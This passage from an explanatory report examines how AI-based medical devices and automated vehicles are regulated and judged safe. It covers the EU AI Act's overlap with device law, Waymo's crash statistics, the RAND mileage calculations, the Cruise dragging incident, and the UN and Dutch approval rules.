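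Device makers, like machinery makers, have complained about the double regulation. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising device law to move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as the Omnibus later did for machinery, and to abolish the five-year limit on certificates. The proposal does not seem to have become law by early December 2026, so medical devices remain in Section A.

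The European Union's Omnibus makes a smaller concession to device makers by letting the Commission limit particular AI Act duties for Section A products if the product law already protects people equally well. For an eye-screening device, the Commission could probably justify limiting the risk management duties, which device law covers in detail. Limiting the rules on training data would be harder to justify because device law has no close equivalent. Until the Commission uses this power or lawmakers pass the revision, makers should expect both laws to apply from August 2028.

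### Devices built on large language models

Under both American and European law, whether software is a medical device depends first on its intended purpose. A general chatbot that can answer questions about eye disease is not normally a medical device, but a product that a company offers for diagnosing eye disease is one, even if both use the same model. US law also exempts some software that gives recommendations to doctors, provided that they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients. A language model that cites a guideline is more likely to qualify than one whose reasoning a doctor cannot check.

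The FDA has not created a separate approval route for generative AI devices. Its digital health advisory committee discussed them in November 2024 and again a year later, when it focused on mental health products. The FDA still weighs benefit against risk, but the evidence is harder to collect. IDx-DR gives one of two answers about one disease, so researchers could count its errors by comparing its answers with expert grading. A language model may give good advice but leave out an urgent warning in the same response, so a trial would first have to define which mistakes count. It might, for example, check only whether the model sends each patient to the right level of care.

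The consistency of answers also needs more attention than it did for IDx-DR. A language model can respond differently when a patient rephrases a question or asks it again, so testers have to run each case several times. And many products rely on a model that another company operates and updates. IDx could freeze its software before the trial, but the makers of these products can freeze the model only if the supplier agrees to keep the tested version available.

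## Driverless cars: safety shown by driving record and safety case

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. They rely on neural networks to recognise other road users, and they have driven far enough for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reports on its web page *Waymo Safety Impact* that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Hardly any other product with learned components has a published record this large.

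### Three yardsticks

The car industry's standards require the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase Waymo also uses for the main goal of its safety work. The phrase doesn't specify an acceptable crash rate, so a company has to argue that it has found the hazards and reduced each one as far as anyone could reasonably expect.

A positive risk balance is easier to measure. It means automated cars cause less harm overall than human drivers. In 2017 a German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated cars.

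The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard than the average driver. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall, which is a form of positive risk balance.

A fleet can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose human drivers in a city have 100 serious crashes per 100 million miles. Drunk, distracted and speeding drivers account for 10 million of those miles and 60 of the crashes. Careful drivers have the other 40 crashes in 90 million miles, or about 44 per 100 million. A driverless fleet with 60 serious crashes per 100 million miles would be well below the city's average and have a positive risk balance, but it would still crash about a third more often than careful drivers.

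Now suppose the company cuts the figure to 20, and five of those crashes happen because the cars don't stop for children getting off school buses. The fleet is much safer than careful drivers on average, but a regulator could still call this risk unreasonable, because the company knows about it and could remove it. In a similar real case, Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Nobody was injured, so the incidents do not appear in any injury rate.

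### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive to show that it kills no more people than human drivers. The American rate was then 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about the report, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence. The calculation uses the same rule as for random tests without a failure, with miles in place of test images. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

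Even this would only show that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. A fleet that kills 20 per cent fewer people than human drivers do would need to drive about 13 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is better. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same and that the test roads resemble the roads where the cars will later drive.

### Starting from prior knowledge

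Before road testing begins, a company usually has some idea of how safe its car is from simulations, track tests and an analysis of the design. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use conservative Bayesian inference to count this knowledge without exaggerating it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends this method.

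Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and has no further opinion about how the probability is spread. Many priors fit this belief, and the method uses the least favourable one. That prior puts the 90 per cent at a tenth of the human rate and the other 10 per cent just above the human rate. This makes a good car as likely as possible to have a death during the test, and a bad car as likely as possible to get through without one.

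Let *p* be the human death rate, *ε* the lower rate and *θ* the assessor's prior confidence in it. For 95 per cent confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, the fleet must drive the following number of miles without a death:

*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

The 19 is 95 divided by 5, the required odds. The table uses the RAND death rate and a tenth of that rate. Its last column shows how often a fleet twice as deadly as human drivers would pass.

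| Prior confidence that the car is ten times safer | Miles without a death | Chance that a fleet twice as deadly passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain test without a prior | 275 million | 0.25% |
| 50% | 300 million | 0.14% |
| 80% | 159 million | 3.1% |
| 90% | 76 million | 19% |

With a prior confidence of 90 per cent, the fleet must drive little more than a quarter of the miles it would otherwise need. A weak prior doesn't reduce the mileage, because the method uses the worst case for everything the assessor left unspecified.

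The method is conservative about the shape of the prior, but it accepts the assessor's 90 per cent prior confidence without checking it. If the assessor was too optimistic and the car is twice as deadly as human drivers, it still has almost a one in five chance of passing, compared with one in 400 in the plain test. At a prior confidence of 95 per cent, the formula requires no driving. The prior confidence would usually have to come from a safety case, and nobody has a reliable way to turn a safety case into a probability.

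A death during the test also raises the required mileage more than in the plain version. Under the least favourable prior after a death, a good car would be so safe that a death is nearly impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the car is bad. The assessor therefore has to state a death rate that no car could beat. If that is a thousandth of the human rate, the fleet in the last row of the table needs about 700 million miles with one death, compared with 435 million in the plain test.

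### Waymo's record

Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties. The comparison excludes motorways because Waymo has driven too little on them. It includes every crash in which the Waymo car and another road user made contact, regardless of fault. The figures below run to June 2026 and cover Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's counts and are calculated as if the human benchmark were exact.

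| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
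| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The reductions are far too large to be due to chance, but they vary by type of crash. Crashes at junctions have almost disappeared, while rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. A driverless car can do less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting others. For head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, the difference (9 against an expected 13) was not statistically significant.

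Waymo has not yet driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. At the RAND rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would have fallen just short of statistical significance. Waymo's record does include a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to evaluate deaths separately, and includes them under serious injuries.

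It also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulation includes only crashes that human drivers had, and a driverless car may cause deaths in ways that no human driver would.

### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo's cars might drive on easier roads than human drivers do, so its benchmark gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, which are often the busier ones. Location matters a great deal, as human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's San Francisco routes and 1.95 in Phoenix. Snow doesn't skew the comparison, because neither the Waymo data nor the human data includes much of it. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, though, and people crash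 more often late at night. It therefore understates the comparable human crash rate if Waymo's cars do an unusually large share of their driving at night, and overstates it if they do an unusually small share.

Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. Waymo assumes that the police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction.

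Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, so the reduction in injuries could come partly from having fewer people to injure. The airbag figures are good evidence against this, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in deployments is just as large as the reduction in injuries.

The choice of benchmark is more contentious. Average drivers include drunk and distracted ones, whereas the British test compares the car with careful drivers. Waymo tests collision avoidance against a model of a sober driver with eyes on the road, but the crash rate of such drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Still, careful drivers would need an injury crash rate below 18 per cent of the average to beat Waymo's. That seems unlikely, because careless drivers also hit careful ones. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by Waymo and the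 insurer Swiss Re supports this view. Waymo's injury claims were 92 per cent lower than those for all human drivers and 90 per cent lower than those for drivers of recent-model cars.

Software updates are a harder problem because the 271.3 million miles combine many versions, and the next version starts with none. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent and that splitting them would leave too little data for each version. The reduction in injury crashes has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles that found an 80 per cent reduction, almost the same as today's.

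A stable average is good evidence that updates have not made the cars much worse so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next update. Waymo said in an earlier post that its cars drove over 4 million miles a week, so a new version might cover 16 million miles in a month. Human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo would expect 11, so a doubling to 22 would probably stand out. But human drivers would have only three or four serious crashes, and a new fault that seriously injures one person a month could be mistaken for chance. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues tried to account for updates by applying models of software that improves over time to 51 months of Waymo's road tests. They used the times a human took over, which are much more frequent than crashes but a poor measure of harm.

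Most of the studies come from Waymo itself. The company has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. It must also report its crashes to the US road safety agency NHTSA, which can investigate if reports seem to be missing. Outsiders can therefore redo the calculation, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Some other companies do not publish their mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which covers every company that reports to NHTSA, can only compare what kinds of crash they have, not how often they crash.

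Driverless cars can cause harm without crashing. The Verge (2026) reported that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such delays rarely appear in the reports to NHTSA, so a city deciding whether to allow more driverless cars should also ask for records of these delays.

### Waymo's safety case and UL 4600

Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, when the new version has no crash record, so it doesn't rely on the crash comparison. The company lists possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for them and tests every new configuration against the criteria. The safety case is the argument that this process leaves no unreasonable risk. The crash record later serves as a check on whether the process worked.

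Relying on the driving record for some of the evidence and the safety case for the rest is sensible, but outsiders can examine only the driving record. Waymo has publicly explained its approach to the safety case, but does not seem to have published the complete argument with its evidence. An independent auditor found that its remote assistance programme, in which employees respond to cars' requests for guidance, follows industry best practice. The audit is useful, but it covers only one part of the operation.

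The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a guide to writing and reviewing such a safety case. It contains long lists of topics that the case must address, including sensor failures, maintenance, unusual road users and what the car does after a crash. These lists are its main strength because they make it harder to forget a hazard. The standard also requires an independent assessment, and the company must monitor indicators while the cars are in use to detect false assumptions in the argument. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test, so a company can follow it and still choose acceptance criteria that others would consider too weak.

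### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after minor crashes of this kind, so it drove about six metres with the woman trapped underneath.

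Shortly before the accident, Cruise had published a comparison in which its cars had 65 per cent fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers. The accident does not contradict this figure. In a table of crash rates, it counts as one injury crash in about five million miles, started by another driver, and the table would look the same if the car had stayed where it was after running the person over. A human driver would probably have stopped and got out to look, and Cruise's car clearly failed the "careful and competent" standard. Every car in the fleet ran the same software and could have done the same, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 cars.

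The company's licence depended at least as much on what it told the authorities. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the accident. The department said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, but Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the whole video, but that connection problems probably interrupted it in some meetings. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although many employees knew about it.

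Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, and in November 2024 it admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following month.

Regulators get most of their evidence about driverless cars from the companies, so this kind of omission undermines both crash statistics and safety cases. The UK's Act makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold relevant information.

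### Approval before or after sale

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which cover matters such as brakes and airbags but not how an automated car should drive. No authority approves the design before sale, but NHTSA can investigate and order a recall afterwards. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, so California could stop Cruise within weeks. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace the state rules with a federal framework.

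In the EU, an authority in one member state must test and approve a vehicle type before sale. Rules from 2022 for fully automated vehicles require the manufacturer to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. These rules have applied only to small series, which Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law, gives as up to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves.

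| System | Check before use | Yardstick | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The maker certifies its own vehicles; some states require permits | No federal one for automated driving | In force |
| European Union | Type approval | No unreasonable risk | In force, mostly for small series |
| United Kingdom | Government authorisation | Careful and competent human driver, and safer roads overall | Government aims for full use from late 2027 |
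| UN Regulation 185 | Type approval | No unreasonable risk, and at least a competent and careful human driver | Not yet in force |

Self-certification lets companies collect evidence on the road sooner, and Waymo's record would probably be much shorter if it had needed approval for each change. But it also exposes the public to the cars before anyone outside the company has judged the argument for safety. The drawback of type approval is that an authority has to decide when hardly any crash data exist, so it must rely on the safety case.

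### The United Nations regulation

A UN forum on vehicle rules voted for two parallel texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026. One, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. The other is a global technical regulation for countries including the United States, which each country may or may not turn into national law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt the global regulation as it stands.

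Regulation 185 will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

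The two texts give manufacturers much the same duties. A manufacturer must run a safety management system that covers the car's whole life, with regular internal and external audits. It must submit a safety case and support it with simulation, track tests and drives on real roads. It must also show that any simulations it uses are credible. The authority can then run its own tests to confirm the results. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises a proposed explanation of the regulation, the assessor may choose scenarios from the claims in the safety case and may test some of them in simulation.

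After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, investigate dangerous events and report them to the authorities. Each car must also record safety-relevant data in a standard format that investigators can retrieve. These duties address much of what went wrong at Cruise, but they depend on the manufacturer to be honest about events that only it has seen.

The rules set no maximum crash rate. They rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark, as the drafting group's co-chair explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft that Sidley analysed does say that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no driver, human or automated, can promise that. In practice, authorities will have to decide what a competent and careful driver would have done in each scenario.

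This flexibility is justified because companies could train for a fixed list of test scenarios, and the list would soon be out of date. But two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case, and under mutual recognition a manufacturer may be able to choose the more lenient authority. Publishing the decisions would help authorities and the public compare them. The first large European approval of an AI driving system suggests that few may be published.

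### The Dutch approval of Tesla's assisted driving

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. It is therefore a driver assistance system and falls outside the new UN rules. RDW assessed it under UN Regulation 171, which covers such systems, and under an EU exemption for new technology that does not fit existing rules. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, an applicant for this exemption must show at least the same level of safety as the existing requirements provide.

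The published evidence consists mainly of totals. Electrek (2026) lists 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, more than 13,000 rides with customers and over 4,500 track scenarios. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, cites data from 1.8 million kilometres, more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing. RDW compared cars that used the system with recent Teslas that did not, but has not published the results. Its data experts also checked Tesla's statistics. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that the assessment has been confidential since Tesla requested this in 2024.

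RDW also weakened its conclusion about the system, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in June. It attributed the system's safety to strict monitoring of the driver.

The distances are short for a claim about injuries. In the American cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about one serious-injury crash per 8 million kilometres, so they would usually have none in 1.8 million. RDW must have compared more frequent events, but outsiders cannot tell which. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". RDW does not explain which incidents count as relevant. Even if there were no serious-injury crashes, that distance would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one per 8 million kilometres. That upper limit is no better than the average human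 rate in those American cities, and Dutch roads are considerably safer.

The figures also describe the driver and the system together. An attentive driver can correct the car's mistakes, so the record will look good as long as drivers stay attentive. They have less reason to stay attentive as the system improves. Popa describes 43 videos, collected by NBC News, of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted while the system was on, and owners who fooled the camera with sunglasses or photographs of themselves. RDW points out that European cars run different software from American ones, so the videos are not direct evidence about the Dutch version. They are still a good reason to publish how well that version monitors drivers.

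RDW has strengthened its supervision since the approval. Tesla must now report every month instead of every year. In November, RDW approved a change that lets the car exceed the speed limit by at most 10 per cent, down from 50 (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The original approval had allowed up to 120 km/h on a road with a limit of 80. It is hard to see how that would meet the standard of a careful and competent driver, although the law treats speeding with an assistance system as the driver's decision.

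Five other EU countries had accepted the Dutch certificate by September without running their own tests. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number at nearly a dozen by late November. Approval for the whole EU requires a vote by the member states, which will next discuss it on 15 December, according to *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (Reuters, 2026). *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi) reports that the European Commission wants further safety changes before it agrees.
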